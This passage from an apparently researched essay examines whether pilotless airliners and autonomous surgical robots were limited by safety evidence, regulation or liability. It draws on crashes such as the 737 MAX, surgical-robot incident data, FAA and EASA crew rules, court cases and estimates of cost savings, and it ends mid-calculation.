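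The Air France crash is stronger evidence against partial automation than against full automation. A fully automated aircraft would have no pilots to startle, and holding the nose angle and thrust steady is easy to program. Newer airliners can also estimate their speed from other sensors. The number of rare failures that automation can't handle does shrink as engineers learn of failures and build in responses, but they often learn of a failure from a crash.

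In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the automation caused the emergency. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high, and the software relied on only one sensor at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, and again on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and 346 people died in the two crashes. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and its safety analysis had assumed that crews would quickly recognize and correct the fault.

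The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same problem with a different crew. With help from an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit, the crew switched off the motor that was moving the tail and flew on to Jakarta. If the aircraft hadn't crashed the next morning, hardly anyone would have heard about that flight. Holbrook and colleagues say events like this are missing from the data.

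More sensors would have prevented both MAX crashes, but extra sensors don't guarantee safety. Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying to Perth in 2008, had three units supplying angle-of-attack data, and one of them produced false spikes. The software compared the three units, but it could still act on the bad data if the spikes came in one rare pattern. That happened twice, and each time the aircraft suddenly dived. More than 100 people were injured before the crew landed. Chandra and colleagues analyzed this flight along with the two MAX crashes, US Airways 1549 and Qantas 32. They found that experienced crews made well-reasoned and timely decisions, though they call such observations somewhat speculative.

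### Robots in the operating room

Manufacturers, hospitals and others report problems with medical devices to a US Food and Drug Administration database. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues found 10,624 reports in it about robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. Broken or burnt pieces of instruments fell into patients, and some instruments gave off electric sparks or moved unintentionally. The rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed roughly constant, at about 83 per 100,000 operations.

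Manufacturers have to report serious problems they learn of, but surgeons don't, so many events never reach the database. News coverage and lawsuits can also lead to a burst of reports about old cases. Some reports lack the details needed to tell what went wrong, and a patient's death during a robotic operation does not mean the robot caused it. The true rate of injuries could be much higher than one in 1,200, while the share that the machine caused could be lower.

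In about 7 percent of the reports, the surgical team stopped using the robot and finished the operation another way, and in 3 percent the team restarted the robot. Teams could finish without the robot because a surgeon who knew how to do so was in the room. A robot that replaced the surgeon would need some other backup when an instrument broke inside a patient.

Surgeons also face rare cases that have nothing to do with broken equipment, because people's anatomy varies. In 1994, Hiatt and colleagues described the arteries of 1,000 donor livers. The arteries followed the textbook arrangement in 757. An artery to the right side of the liver had an unusual origin in 106, one to the left side did in 97, and arteries to both sides did in 23. The main artery branched off a different vessel in 15 and came straight from the aorta, the body's largest artery, in 2. Almost a quarter of the livers were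 unusual, but the rarest arrangement appeared once in 500.

A robot that learned from 50 of these livers, chosen at random, would have about a 90 percent chance of never seeing the rarest type. The variations matter for gallbladder removal because an artery in an unusual position can run close to the duct the surgeon has to cut. A surgeon may not have seen that exact arrangement either, but knows that unusual ones exist, and can stop, free more tissue or ask a colleague.

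### How many flights it would take

Suppose engineers built a pilotless airliner that handled everything they could think of. To show by flying it that it was safe enough, they would need a very long record without a crash.

If the chance of a fatal accident on each flight is p, the chance of n flights in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper limit on p is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 flights without a fatal accident, for example, one can be 95 percent confident that the fatal accident rate is below about one in 100.

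The table applies the rule to some possible targets. It assumes a fleet of 500 pilotless airliners that each make four flights a day, for a total of 730,000 flights a year. For comparison, airlines worldwide made 34.9 million departures in 2016, according to Wikipedia, and make somewhat more today.

| Target for fatal accidents | Flights needed without one | Time for 500 aircraft | Time for all the world's airliners |
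|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4 years | 1 month |
| Below 2 in 10 million, the rate Holbrook and colleagues give | 15 million | 21 years | 5 months |
| Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 41 years | 10 months |

The last column only gives a sense of scale, since no airline would hand its whole fleet to an unproven system. An aircraft whose true rate was exactly one in 10 million would average three fatal accidents in 30 million flights, and would have only a 5 percent chance of having none. To have an even chance of passing the test, it would need to be more than four times safer than the target. A single accident along the way would raise the number of flights needed to about 47 million.

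The calculation also assumes that the aircraft stays the same. In practice, engineers would change the software whenever they found a fault, and strictly speaking the count would then start again. Holbrook and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with ordinary safety improvements. Fatal accidents are so rare that an improvement can take up to six years to show up in the statistics.

Proving safety takes far fewer trials in surgery, because complications are much more common. Surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly three in 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals. A robot would need about 1,000 operations without such an injury to show that it was no worse, which a few large hospitals could do in a year. SRT-H worked on eight gallbladders from dead pigs, far fewer than that. But no robot had yet reached the point where such a trial would make sense, so the difficulty of proving safety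 is not what kept robots from operating alone.

### Whether there is a faster way

Engineers have several faster ways to prove a new aircraft safe than flying it 30 million times and counting the crashes. Supporters of pilotless aircraft can reasonably argue that these methods would work for software too.

Simulation is one way to generate rare events. A computer can run millions of flights overnight, with engines failing and sensors icing up in every combination the engineers can think of. This works very well for known problems, and it would have exposed the flaw in the MAX software if someone had tested it with a false sensor reading and realistic pilot reactions. Simulation is much weaker for problems nobody has thought of, which Sarter and colleagues expect to need a pilot. Even thirty million simulated flights won't test how the software handles a broken oil pipe unless someone has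 included that failure in the simulator.

Another approach is shadow operation, in which the software runs on ordinary flights and records what it would have done while the pilots fly. This exposes the software to real surprises at no risk to passengers. If half the world's airliners carried it, it would go through more than 17 million flights a year. But once the software and the pilots disagree, the flight follows the pilots' decision, and nobody sees where the software's choice would have led. If the software had been running on US Airways Flight 1549 and had chosen LaGuardia instead of the Hudson, engineers would have had to simulate the rest of the flight, though they would have started from a real emergency.

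Gradual release starts where an accident would do the least harm. In 2011 James Albaugh, head of Boeing's airliner business, expected pilotless freighters to come first, probably on routes over water. That would protect passengers but produce little evidence about safety. A hundred freighters making two flights a day would complete 73,000 flights in a year. If none crashed, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the accident rate of about one in 24,000 flights. That limit is about 200 times the rate for airliners today.

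The best way to gather evidence faster is probably to keep pilots aboard and count how often they have to step in. Interventions are far more common than crashes, so engineers could learn from thousands of events instead of waiting for a crash. They would still have to judge which interventions were necessary, since a nervous pilot may take over from software that was about to do the right thing. The pilots would also have to stay alert through years of uneventful flights, and the Air France crew had trouble taking over after less than four hours.

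## Rules and certification

Engineers could test a self-flying airliner with pilots aboard and count how often the pilots stepped in, but the law required airlines to fly with at least two pilots in 2003 and still did in 2026. Surgery has separate rules for which robots a company may sell and who may operate on patients. The rules in both fields may have kept working machines out of use, or they may have reflected a lack of evidence that such machines were safe.

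### Two pilots in the cockpit

The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires US airlines to fly with at least two pilots. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules, had the same wording in February 2026. The rule applies regardless of equipment, so an airline with a perfect autopilot would still need two pilots.

The rules for smaller commercial aircraft are looser. The eCFR's *Composition of flight crew* requires charter operators to use a second pilot on aircraft with ten or more passenger seats. Below that size, the FAA can authorize an operator to fly passengers through cloud with one pilot and an approved autopilot. US regulators had therefore accepted a machine in place of a second pilot, but only where a crash would kill about ten people at most.

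The regulator must separately certify that an aircraft design is safe enough. Part 25, the US certification standard for airliners, does not forbid a design for one pilot. But in *Minimum Flightcrew* (1993), guidance still active in 2026, the FAA wrote that it had been "reluctant" to approve one, mainly because a lone pilot might fall ill.

The FAA supported this with accident data from January 1980 to July 1989. In private flying, 262 pilots became incapacitated and 180 people died. In charter and commuter flying, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths. According to the agency, all of these deaths occurred on flights with a single pilot. In all 51 airline cases, the other pilot recovered the aircraft normally.

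These figures do not measure the extra risk of flying alone, because private pilots face looser medical checks and investigators hear mostly about the cases that end in a crash. But airlines had about five such cases a year, and most of those flights would probably have crashed if they had carried only one pilot and no system able to land the aircraft.

A manufacturer also has to show that the remaining crew can land safely if one pilot becomes incapacitated at any point in a flight. A one-pilot airliner would have no remaining crew, so to be safe it would have to be able to land itself from anywhere on its route, which would take much of the technology of a pilotless airliner. Formally, incapacitation counts as a factor only where another rule already requires two pilots, according to CustomsMobile. But the FAA's reluctance came from the risk that a lone pilot would become incapacitated,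 and rewording the rule would not remove that risk.

The FAA also checks that the crew can handle the workload. Test crews fly realistic routes in bad weather and heavy traffic, with some equipment broken, and compare their workload with that in a cockpit airlines have used safely. The agency warned that this comparison is less useful when a new design greatly changes the level of automation.

### Failures that should never happen

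The equipment has to meet a separate standard. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains that the worse a failure's effect, the rarer the failure has to be.

| Severity of the failure | Effect on the crew | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly more work | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Too much work to rely on the crew | About 1 in 10 million or less |
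| Catastrophic | Death or incapacitation, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. The probabilities are guidelines, and a manufacturer that meets them on paper may still not convince the FAA.

The severity of a failure depends partly on what the pilots can do about it. If an autopilot switches itself off in calm weather, an alert crew takes over, and the failure may count as minor. In an aircraft with no pilots and no backup, the same failure would be catastrophic and would have to be up to a million times rarer. Removing the crew therefore makes the standard stricter for equipment that airliners already carry, even before anyone adds software to replace the pilots.

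Software is hard to fit into this scheme because it does not wear out as a pump does. A programming mistake is there from the first flight but has no effect until a particular situation triggers it. In 1998 an advisory group raised the concern that the usual methods might not be adequate for complex, software-based systems. Manufacturers now also show how they specified, wrote and checked the software. This works best when engineers can write down in advance what the software should do, which is much easier for holding an altitude than for handling the many kinds of rare emergencies.

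The standard also depends on realistic assumptions about how pilots respond to failures, and Boeing's were wrong for the 737 MAX. Congress later told the FAA to make manufacturers document failures and pilots' response times more clearly, and the 2024 guidance does this. The MAX showed that certification can also be too lenient, even for automation much simpler than a system that could replace a pilot.

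### Flights that cross a border

The Chicago Convention of 1944, which nearly every country has joined, governs international flights. Article 8 forbids pilotless aircraft from flying over another country without that country's special authorization. A pilotless flight from Frankfurt to Singapore would need permission from every country on the way, and any of them could refuse or set conditions.

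ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, sets more detailed standards. For commercial flights at night or on instruments, they permit a single pilot only in a propeller aircraft with no more than nine passenger seats and a takeoff weight of up to 5,700 kilograms. An Airbus A320 can weigh more than ten times as much. A country can depart from ICAO standards if it notifies the agency, but other countries do not have to accept the change. If the United States had dropped its two-pilot rule in 2015, its airlines could have used the change on domestic flights but perhaps not abroad.

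Allerton had foreseen that pilotless airliners would depend on other countries' cooperation. Brain's essay dealt with costs and computers and left out the treaty.

### Rules for surgical robots and surgeons

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a surgical robot. Most robots have taken a route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, and it can work differently only if the differences don't raise different questions about safety and effectiveness.

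The FDA cleared the da Vinci surgical robot in 2000 through its 510(k) route, which is for devices substantially equivalent to ones already on the market. The robot was a new kind of machine, but a surgeon still directed every movement, as with ordinary keyhole instruments. A robot that chose where to cut without a surgeon's direction would raise new questions, such as whether it could identify an unusual artery or detect bleeding outside the camera's view. Its maker would probably need a stricter review, either De Novo, which is for new devices of low or moderate risk, or premarket approval, which is for the highest-risk devices and usually requires clinical trials.

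Some automated machines have passed these reviews. The FDA gave premarket approval to the first laser for correcting nearsightedness in 1995, and authorized Aquablation, a water-jet prostate treatment, through the De Novo route in 2017. Surgeons in Germany were using Robodoc on patients in the mid-1990s, but the FDA did not clear it for general sale until 2008.

A robot that replaced surgeons would face a second set of rules, because US states license people to practice medicine. A surgeon must earn a medical degree, pass examinations and complete supervised training, then get the hospital's permission for each kind of operation. No state has an equivalent procedure for a machine.

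In 2017 Guang-Zhong Yang and other robotics researchers proposed a scale to show where the two sets of rules would conflict. At level 0 the robot only follows the surgeon's movements, as the da Vinci does. At level 1 it helps guide the surgeon's hand, and at level 2 it carries out a particular task. At level 3 it proposes plans and the surgeon chooses one. At level 4 it makes medical decisions under a surgeon's supervision, and at level 5 it operates without supervision. The researchers pointed out that a robot at level 5, and possibly at level 4, would be practicing medicine, which the FDA does not regulate.

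Few robots had come near that point. Audrey Lee and colleagues (2024) sorted 49 surgical robots that the FDA had allowed onto the market between 2015 and 2023, using a similar scale that started at level 1. They put 86 percent on level 1, 6 percent on level 3 and none higher, so the licensing problem at the top of the scale was still theoretical. Companies could sell robots that did part of an operation by themselves, and a few did.

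### The Cessna Citation exemptions

The FAA let some pilots fly alone in jets that normally needed two pilots. Cessna certified some versions of its Citation 500 series of small business jets under the rules for small aircraft, and a pilot could fly those alone if the jet had certain extra equipment. It certified others under Part 25, the airliner standard, with a crew of two.

In 1984 the FAA gave Cessna an exemption that allowed one pilot in the Part 25 versions too. Some people objected on safety grounds. The FAA answered at the time that no data specifically showed that flying the small-aircraft versions with one pilot was less safe than flying the others with two, according to its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026). The agency expected the exemption to save operators money and to produce data that could help it decide whether to change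 the general rule.

Later the FAA gave such exemptions to flight schools and other training providers, which trained and tested pilots, then signed their logbooks to show that they could fly alone. The arrangement was awkward because the provider held the exemption but the pilot needed it. The provider had no further part in the pilot's flying, and a pilot might not learn that the exemption had lapsed.

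In 2024 the FAA discovered that some companies were offering training under other companies' exemptions, and began a wider review. The agency found incomplete records, training in devices that the exemptions' conditions did not allow, and improper tests by examiners, some of whom had falsified records. Of 14 exemption holders in one category of training provider, 13 lost their exemption or could not extend it, either because they broke the conditions or because they did not answer the agency's questions.

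The agency also reviewed 18 years of accidents and found that Part 25 Citations flown by one pilot had about twice the accident rate of the Citation models approved for one pilot. It cited two crashes from 2025, though investigators had not yet settled the cause of either. The first, near San Diego in May, killed six people aboard and injured eight on the ground. Its pilot had received an improper test six months earlier. The second was in December at Statesville, North Carolina, where a Citation crashed without a qualified second pilot. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reported that all seven people aboard died.

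The FAA announced on September 25, 2026 that it was ending the exemptions, and the change took effect on September 29. Pilots who had legally flown alone, some for years, now needed a second pilot. That day the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) and Citation Jet Pilots, an owners' and pilots' group, asked for a pause of at least 90 days and a joint working group. *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports their complaint that the FAA had not released the accident data, so nobody else could analyze it or separate the operators who followed the rules from those who did not. Citation Jet Pilots had already filed freedom of information requests for the data.

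The groups had good reason to ask, because the FAA calculated its accident rate per aircraft, not per hour flown. If the older jets flew 300 hours a year and the newer ones 150, twice as many accidents per aircraft would mean the same rate per hour. The FAA also compared single-pilot operations in some jets with single-pilot operations in others, so the comparison does not directly show whether two pilots would have been safer. According to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026), FAA head Bryan Bedford described the result in October as more than twice the accident record of two-pilot operations. That would be much stronger evidence for the second pilot, but the agency's notice does not make that comparison.

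The evidence of falsified and missing records was firmer. It undermined the exemptions, which were based on the promise that special training would make up for the missing pilot, because the FAA could no longer tell who had received that training.

Bedford told a business aviation convention in October that the FAA could have worked better with the industry and would keep talking to it. The industry groups proposed extra training and a supplemental type certificate, which is the FAA's approval to modify an existing aircraft. Bedford thought this route deserved a closer look but said any exemption had to be at least as safe as the normal rule. Ryan (2026) notes in *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* that the FAA had not announced a policy change or a timetable.

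The exemption let pilots fly alone in jets whose basic design dates from around 1970. It did not depend on a new autopilot that could do the second pilot's work. The accidents are therefore not evidence of how a highly automated cockpit would perform. The October proposal would come a little closer to testing that, because the FAA would judge the equipment as well as the pilot.

Regulators allowed exceptions to the two-pilot rule for 42 years and learned little from them. The 1984 exemption was supposed to produce safety data, but when the FAA ended the program in 2026, it still published no accident rate per hour flown.

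### Europe's plans for smaller crews and for AI

European rules also require at least two pilots on large commercial airliners, but EASA spent several years looking for a way to relax them. Around the end of 2022, it asked ICAO to prepare a framework for airliners with smaller crews or a single pilot, according to AVweb's *Europe Urges Automation, FAA Stresses Stick And Rudder*. It planned to start with one pilot in the cockpit during cruise. In *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023), an EASA official said this could not start before 2027 and would at first be used only to help pilots get proper rest. If single-pilot cruise proved safe, long-haul crews of three or four could eventually shrink to two.

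Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reports that in January 2025 EASA postponed its decision on reduced-crew flights from 2027 to 2030. Later that year, the study EASA had commissioned could not show that these flights would be as safe as two-pilot flights.

EASA now wants new cockpit technology to show a benefit in ordinary two-pilot flying before the agency would consider smaller crews again. It describes a "smart cockpit" that would lighten the workload and detect when a pilot is tired or ill. It also wants a way to prevent security threats, which matters more when one person is alone at the controls. The twelve new rulemaking tasks in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) include better alerting systems for existing large aircraft but nothing new on reduced crews.

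This removes one obstacle to gathering evidence. A system that monitors pilots for illness can run on thousands of flights with a second pilot in the cockpit, and engineers can check its alarms against what the second pilot noticed, though the data will not show how a pilot copes with flying alone for hours.

Cockpit AI is going through a similar process. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first rules for AI in aviation, which cover systems that assist or work with people. Public comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

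In June 2026 EASA extended its concept paper, which sets out its early thinking, beyond assistance to what it calls advanced automation, including uses in which the person responsible is elsewhere or not present at all. The paper is not a rule, however, and the cockpit system among the finalists in the agency's AI competition that September only helps crews compare their options. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, stressed that the pilot still makes the decisions.

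### The campaign for two pilots

Pilots' unions have fought these plans from the start. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), which represents pilots in North America, and the international pilots' federation IFALPA lead a campaign called Safety Starts with 2. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined on December 6, 2026, bringing in cabin crew, ground staff, engineers and air traffic controllers. The ITF's members had voted in October 2024 to oppose any cut in crews, according to its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

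Pilots' unions argue that one pilot flies while the other monitors, that the two check each other's decisions, and that either can take over if the other falls ill. Accident data and simulator studies support all three points. The unions also accuse manufacturers and airlines of putting cost before safety. ECA, which represents European pilots, warns that regulators could end up serving the manufacturers they oversee, and cites the 737 MAX.

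ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* openly lists protecting jobs across aviation among the unions' reasons for keeping two pilots. Another reason is that first officers learn to be captains by sitting beside one. The paper also claims that decades of research show the risks of flying with one pilot outweigh any savings. This claim goes further than the study for EASA, which did not weigh the savings.

The unions' recent campaign against smaller crews cannot explain why airliners still had two pilots in 2015 or 2023, because the rule requiring two pilots is much older. But pilots' unions had opposed smaller crews long before that campaign, and they lost at least once. Around 1980, the Air Line Pilots Association fought to keep a third crew member on new jets. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly them safely, and airlines went on to drop the flight engineer.

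### Whether rules were the cause

Rules made pilotless airliners harder to introduce. US regulations set a fixed minimum number of pilots rather than a safety target that a better machine could meet. Airlines could not fly passengers with one pilot to find out how safe it was, so regulators lacked the evidence to change the rule. Manufacturers would also have hesitated to spend billions on an aircraft that airlines could not legally use as intended. Some of the technology may not exist because the rule discouraged people from building it.

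Regulators changed crew rules when they had evidence, and were not simply defending the two-pilot crew. Until the mid-1960s, US rules required a flight engineer on any airliner above a certain weight. The FAA replaced the weight limit with a workload test, and manufacturers automated enough of the engineer's work to pass it. The agency later allowed an autopilot in place of a second pilot on small charter aircraft, and let some Citation jets fly with one pilot. EASA asked ICAO for a path to smaller crews before anyone had shown that such crews were safe.

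Armed forces offer a rough test of what happens without the airline rule, because they set their own crew sizes and the Chicago Convention does not cover military aircraft. The US Air Force has flown drones for decades, but its C-17 transport still carries two pilots. In 2022 it tried flying a KC-46 tanker with one pilot at the controls, as an option for wartime, but kept an instructor pilot aboard. The comparison is imperfect, because military transports differ from airliners and generals may be as cautious as regulators. Still, the Air Force did not routinely remove the second pilot, although it was free to and had a strong reason to spare crews.

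Rules do not appear to have been the main obstacle, since no manufacturer is known to have applied to certify a pilotless airliner. Boeing had no plans for one in 2004, and the manufacturers who later approached EASA asked only for a single pilot during cruise. This suggests that the rules mostly reflected a lack of evidence that the machines were safe. Once someone had a working machine, the rules would have delayed its use, possibly for a long time. EASA needed years just to consider one pilot in cruise, and moving to none would also require changes to ICAO's standards and permission from other countries.

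The argument that regulation held back automation is even weaker for surgery. The best evidence for it is Robodoc, which German surgeons used for more than a decade before US regulators cleared it. The 510(k) route may also have steered companies toward robots that resemble existing tools, because those were cheaper to get approved. But the FDA approved machines that cut by themselves, including eye lasers and the prostate water jet, when companies showed that they worked. It can also authorize trials of unapproved devices on patients, so a company with a promising robot surgeon would have had a legal way to test it. Nobody had a robot ready for such a trial in 2025, so no state medical board had to decide whether to license one.

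## Court cases, liability and the money to be saved

Any company that sold a pilotless airliner or a robot surgeon would have faced lawsuits when the machine hurt someone. Fear of those lawsuits may be one reason nobody sold one. But companies often accept legal risks when enough money is at stake, and airlines spend billions of dollars a year on pilots.

### Who pays now

When an operation goes wrong in the United States, the patient can sue the surgeon for negligence, meaning care below the standard of a competent surgeon. The surgeon's malpractice insurance usually covers any damages. The patient can also sue the hospital, which is liable for its employees' negligence and has its own duty to check that its surgeons are competent. The manufacturer of a surgical robot is liable if the robot was defective or if the company did not properly warn of its dangers.

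After an airline crash, families can claim compensation from the airline, which is legally responsible for its pilots' mistakes. On international flights, a 1999 treaty called the Montreal Convention requires the airline to pay up to about $200,000 for each death even if it did nothing wrong. Above that amount, the airline can avoid paying by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was entirely at fault. Families and the airline can also sue the aircraft manufacturer.

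Manufacturers already pay for defects, but not usually for a surgeon's or a pilot's bad judgment. If a machine made those judgments, its mistakes would be product faults, and the company that designed it would be the obvious one to sue. Airlines and hospitals would still bear some of the liability. The Montreal Convention applies whether or not anyone is in the cockpit, so an airline would still owe the families compensation and would then try to recover it from the manufacturer.

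### The Robodoc case in Germany

In September 1995 a woman in Germany had a hip replacement in which Robodoc milled the cavity in her thighbone. The surgeon placed the implant exactly, but the operation damaged a nerve and left her with trouble using her leg and foot. She sued the clinic, its medical director and the surgeon, but not Robodoc's manufacturer. In June 2006 she lost in Germany's highest civil court (Bundesgerichtshof, *VI ZR 323/04*).

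The court did not consider it a mistake to use Robodoc, since doctors could try a new method if they had responsibly weighed its likely benefits and dangers against those of the standard treatment. The judges also found no error by the surgeon. A medical expert had testified that fitting a new hip socket, which Robodoc did not do, can overstretch the nerve because there is so little room, and that a surgeon cannot always prevent this. The patient's lawyers pointed out that the operation had lasted five and a half hours, but the expert thought that her anatomy and the time needed to set up the machine could explain this.

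The judges did fault the doctors for not telling her that a method this new might carry unknown risks. She lost anyway, because her injury was a known risk that the doctors had warned her about when they explained conventional surgery.

German law was fairly tolerant of a new machine in this case. A 2003 study found more nerve injuries with Robodoc than with surgery by hand, but the court judged the doctors by what people knew in 1995. This ruling doesn't show how other Robodoc patients fared, especially any who settled privately.

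It also suggests that a manufacturer would not automatically pay for every bad result of a robot working alone. Without a surgeon to sue, the patient would have had to prove that the machine was defective. That could be difficult if careful surgeons sometimes cause the same injury.

### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

The American case involved a da Vinci robot, which a surgeon controls throughout the operation. In September 2008 Scott Bildsten, a urologist, used one to remove Fred Taylor's prostate at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State. Bildsten had removed between 80 and 100 prostates by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Taylor's was the first he removed with the robot unsupervised.

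Intuitive, the manufacturer, had advised surgeons to start with simple cases, but Taylor's was not simple. The company recommended a body mass index below 30, and Taylor's was 39. It advised against operating on people who had had lower abdominal surgery, and Taylor had had three such operations. It also warned that the patient should be tilted steeply, head down, which Bildsten did not do because of Taylor's weight.

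During the operation Taylor's rectal wall tore, and the surgeons had to switch to open surgery to repair it. Taylor was left incontinent and unable to walk without help, and died about four years later. A doctor testified that the complications had hastened Taylor's death.

Taylor sued the surgeon, the surgeon's partner, their practice and the hospital, and later added Intuitive as a defendant. All the defendants except Intuitive settled before trial. Intuitive's expert witness told the jury that the surgeon, Bildsten, had been negligent, and the jury decided that the company had given him adequate warnings.

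In 2017 the Washington Supreme Court threw out that verdict and ordered a new trial in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* The case depended on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer does not have to warn patients directly if it warns their doctor, who can explain the risks to them. Intuitive argued that warning the doctor was also enough for the hospital. The court disagreed because the hospital had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it. Harrison had approved Bildsten after two supervised operations, while experts testified that surgeons needed 150 to 250 to become confident. The judges compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual just as its pilots do.

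The court also ruled that strict liability applied to the warnings, so Taylor's family would have to prove only that the warnings were inadequate, not that Intuitive had been careless. Miller (2017), a partner at a law firm, called the ruling an "unwarranted expansion" of the law in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*. The state's hospital association had also sided with Intuitive, although the ruling entitled hospitals to more information. A hospital that has received a warning may find it harder to argue later that it was not at fault.

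Even so, having a human surgeon was useful to Intuitive's defense. The court said the trial judge was right to let jurors consider whether Bildsten's negligence was the real cause of the injury, which would have cleared the company. If the robot had chosen the patient and operated by itself, Intuitive could not have blamed a surgeon. The company would also have had to explain why its machine operated against the company's own advice about patients' weight and earlier surgery.

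### Boeing's payments over the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had two pilots, but the company still paid for two crashes that the plane's software had helped to cause. Boeing defended the software at first. In April 2019 Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, stressed that pilots could follow procedures to counter the fault.

By November 2021 Boeing had dropped this argument. FlightGlobal reported that it accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian Airlines crash in an agreement with all but two of the families suing it, and promised not to blame the captain, the first officer or anyone else. According to AviationPros, the agreement also cleared the companies that had made the sensor and written the software to Boeing's specification. In return, Boeing avoided punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish a company. Any trials would therefore cover only how much each family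 should receive.

Relatives of 115 of the 157 victims had sued by March 2021, and 30 cases were still open in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Boeing settled most of the cases for undisclosed amounts. CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026) reports two jury awards in Chicago: $49.5 million in May 2026 to the family of Samya Stumo, who was 24, and $29 million in August to the family of Michael Ryan, a United Nations engineer. Few families went to trial, so these awards may not be typical.

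Boeing also faced a criminal charge for deceiving the FAA about the software. Its first deal with prosecutors was worth $2.5 billion, mainly $1.7 billion to airlines for revenue they lost while the MAX was grounded, $500 million to the victims' families and a $243.6 million penalty to the government (Michigan Public, 2021). Prosecutors later decided that Boeing had broken the deal. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), the company agreed to pay the families another $444.5 million and the government another $243.6 million, and to spend at least $455 million on its compliance and safety programs. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, and some families' attempts to overturn the decision failed in 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. The Boeing Company*).

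The two deals cost Boeing about $3.2 billion, excluding private settlements, jury awards and spending on its own programs. An honest manufacturer with the same faulty software would not have owed criminal penalties, but it would probably still have had to compensate families and airlines.

Having pilots aboard did not protect Boeing from liability once investigators traced the crashes to its software. Pilots protect a manufacturer more when the aircraft works and the crew makes the mistake, as when the TransAsia captain shut down the wrong engine. On a pilotless aircraft, the manufacturer would probably have to pay for that kind of accident too.

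### What airlines hoped to save

Most published estimates of the savings date from 2017 and came from companies with an interest in the subject. The investment bank UBS, which advises investors in aerospace companies, estimated that pilotless aircraft could save $35 billion a year. Oliver Wyman, a consultancy that advises airlines, put the figure at $110 billion, or $60 billion if one pilot stayed in the cockpit. Its consultants Bouchard and Baggioni (2017) also thought passengers might see single-pilot airliners within three to five years, but that had not happened by the end of 2026.

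About $5 billion of the UBS figure came from business jets and helicopters, though news reports often described it as savings for airlines. Grams luftfartsblogg's *Pilotless Commercial Aircraft?* (2019) puts the savings on pilots at the airlines UBS covered at more than $26 billion. Another $1 billion came from flying more efficiently, which UBS assumed would cut the industry's $133 billion fuel bill by 1 percent. Adams attributes the remaining $3 billion to lower insurance premiums, while a Guardian article in the South China Morning Post attributes it to pilot training.

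The two companies' estimates are hard to reconcile. UBS valued the work of all the pilots at about $31 billion, yet Bouchard and Baggioni expected to save almost twice as much by removing half of them. They published no breakdown, but they assumed that automation could cut fuel use by up to 6 percent, which would save only about $8 billion on the fuel bill that UBS used. Cheaper aircraft and more flexible schedules, which they also mentioned, would have to account for much of the rest.

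UBS also thought that passengers might not trust pilotless aircraft until the middle of the century. The date in the title of AVweb's *Pilotless Transport Aircraft By 2025 Says UBS* referred only to when the technology might be feasible, so UBS was not forecasting that airlines would be saving $35 billion a year by 2025, though a reader who saw only the headline might have thought so.

Around 2020, aviation analyst Brian Foley estimated how single-pilot airliners would affect jobs. According to AOPA's *Will computers ever fly alone?*, he reasoned that each airliner needs about ten pilots, so if a tenth of the 48,400 airliners expected by 2039 flew with one pilot, airlines would need nearly 50,000 fewer pilots. But that is the total needed to fly those aircraft with two-person crews. Removing one pilot from each crew would reduce the number needed by about 24,000. In the same article, NASA's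 Kenneth Goodrich suggested that pilots might even gain jobs, because airlines could afford to fly smaller aircraft to towns they ignored.

Some airlines also wanted pilotless aircraft because they expected a shortage of pilots, according to Fortune's *Boeing Is Studying Pilotless Jets* (2017). A shortage would raise pilots' pay and so increase the savings from replacing them.

### The savings on one flight

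The Newark to San Juan flight that Midkiff and colleagues described can serve as an example. Suppose the aircraft makes three flights of that length a day for 350 days a year, or 1,050 flights. The inputs are as follows:

- **Pilots.** Airlines typically employ ten pilots per aircraft, according to CBS News. The median American airline pilot earned $232,140 in 2025, and benefits, training and hotels might add a third. Ten pilots then cost about $3.1 million a year, or $2,950 a flight.
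- **Ground monitoring.** Bouchard and Baggioni expected one pilot on the ground to watch up to five flights. A fifth of one pilot's cost is $295 a flight.
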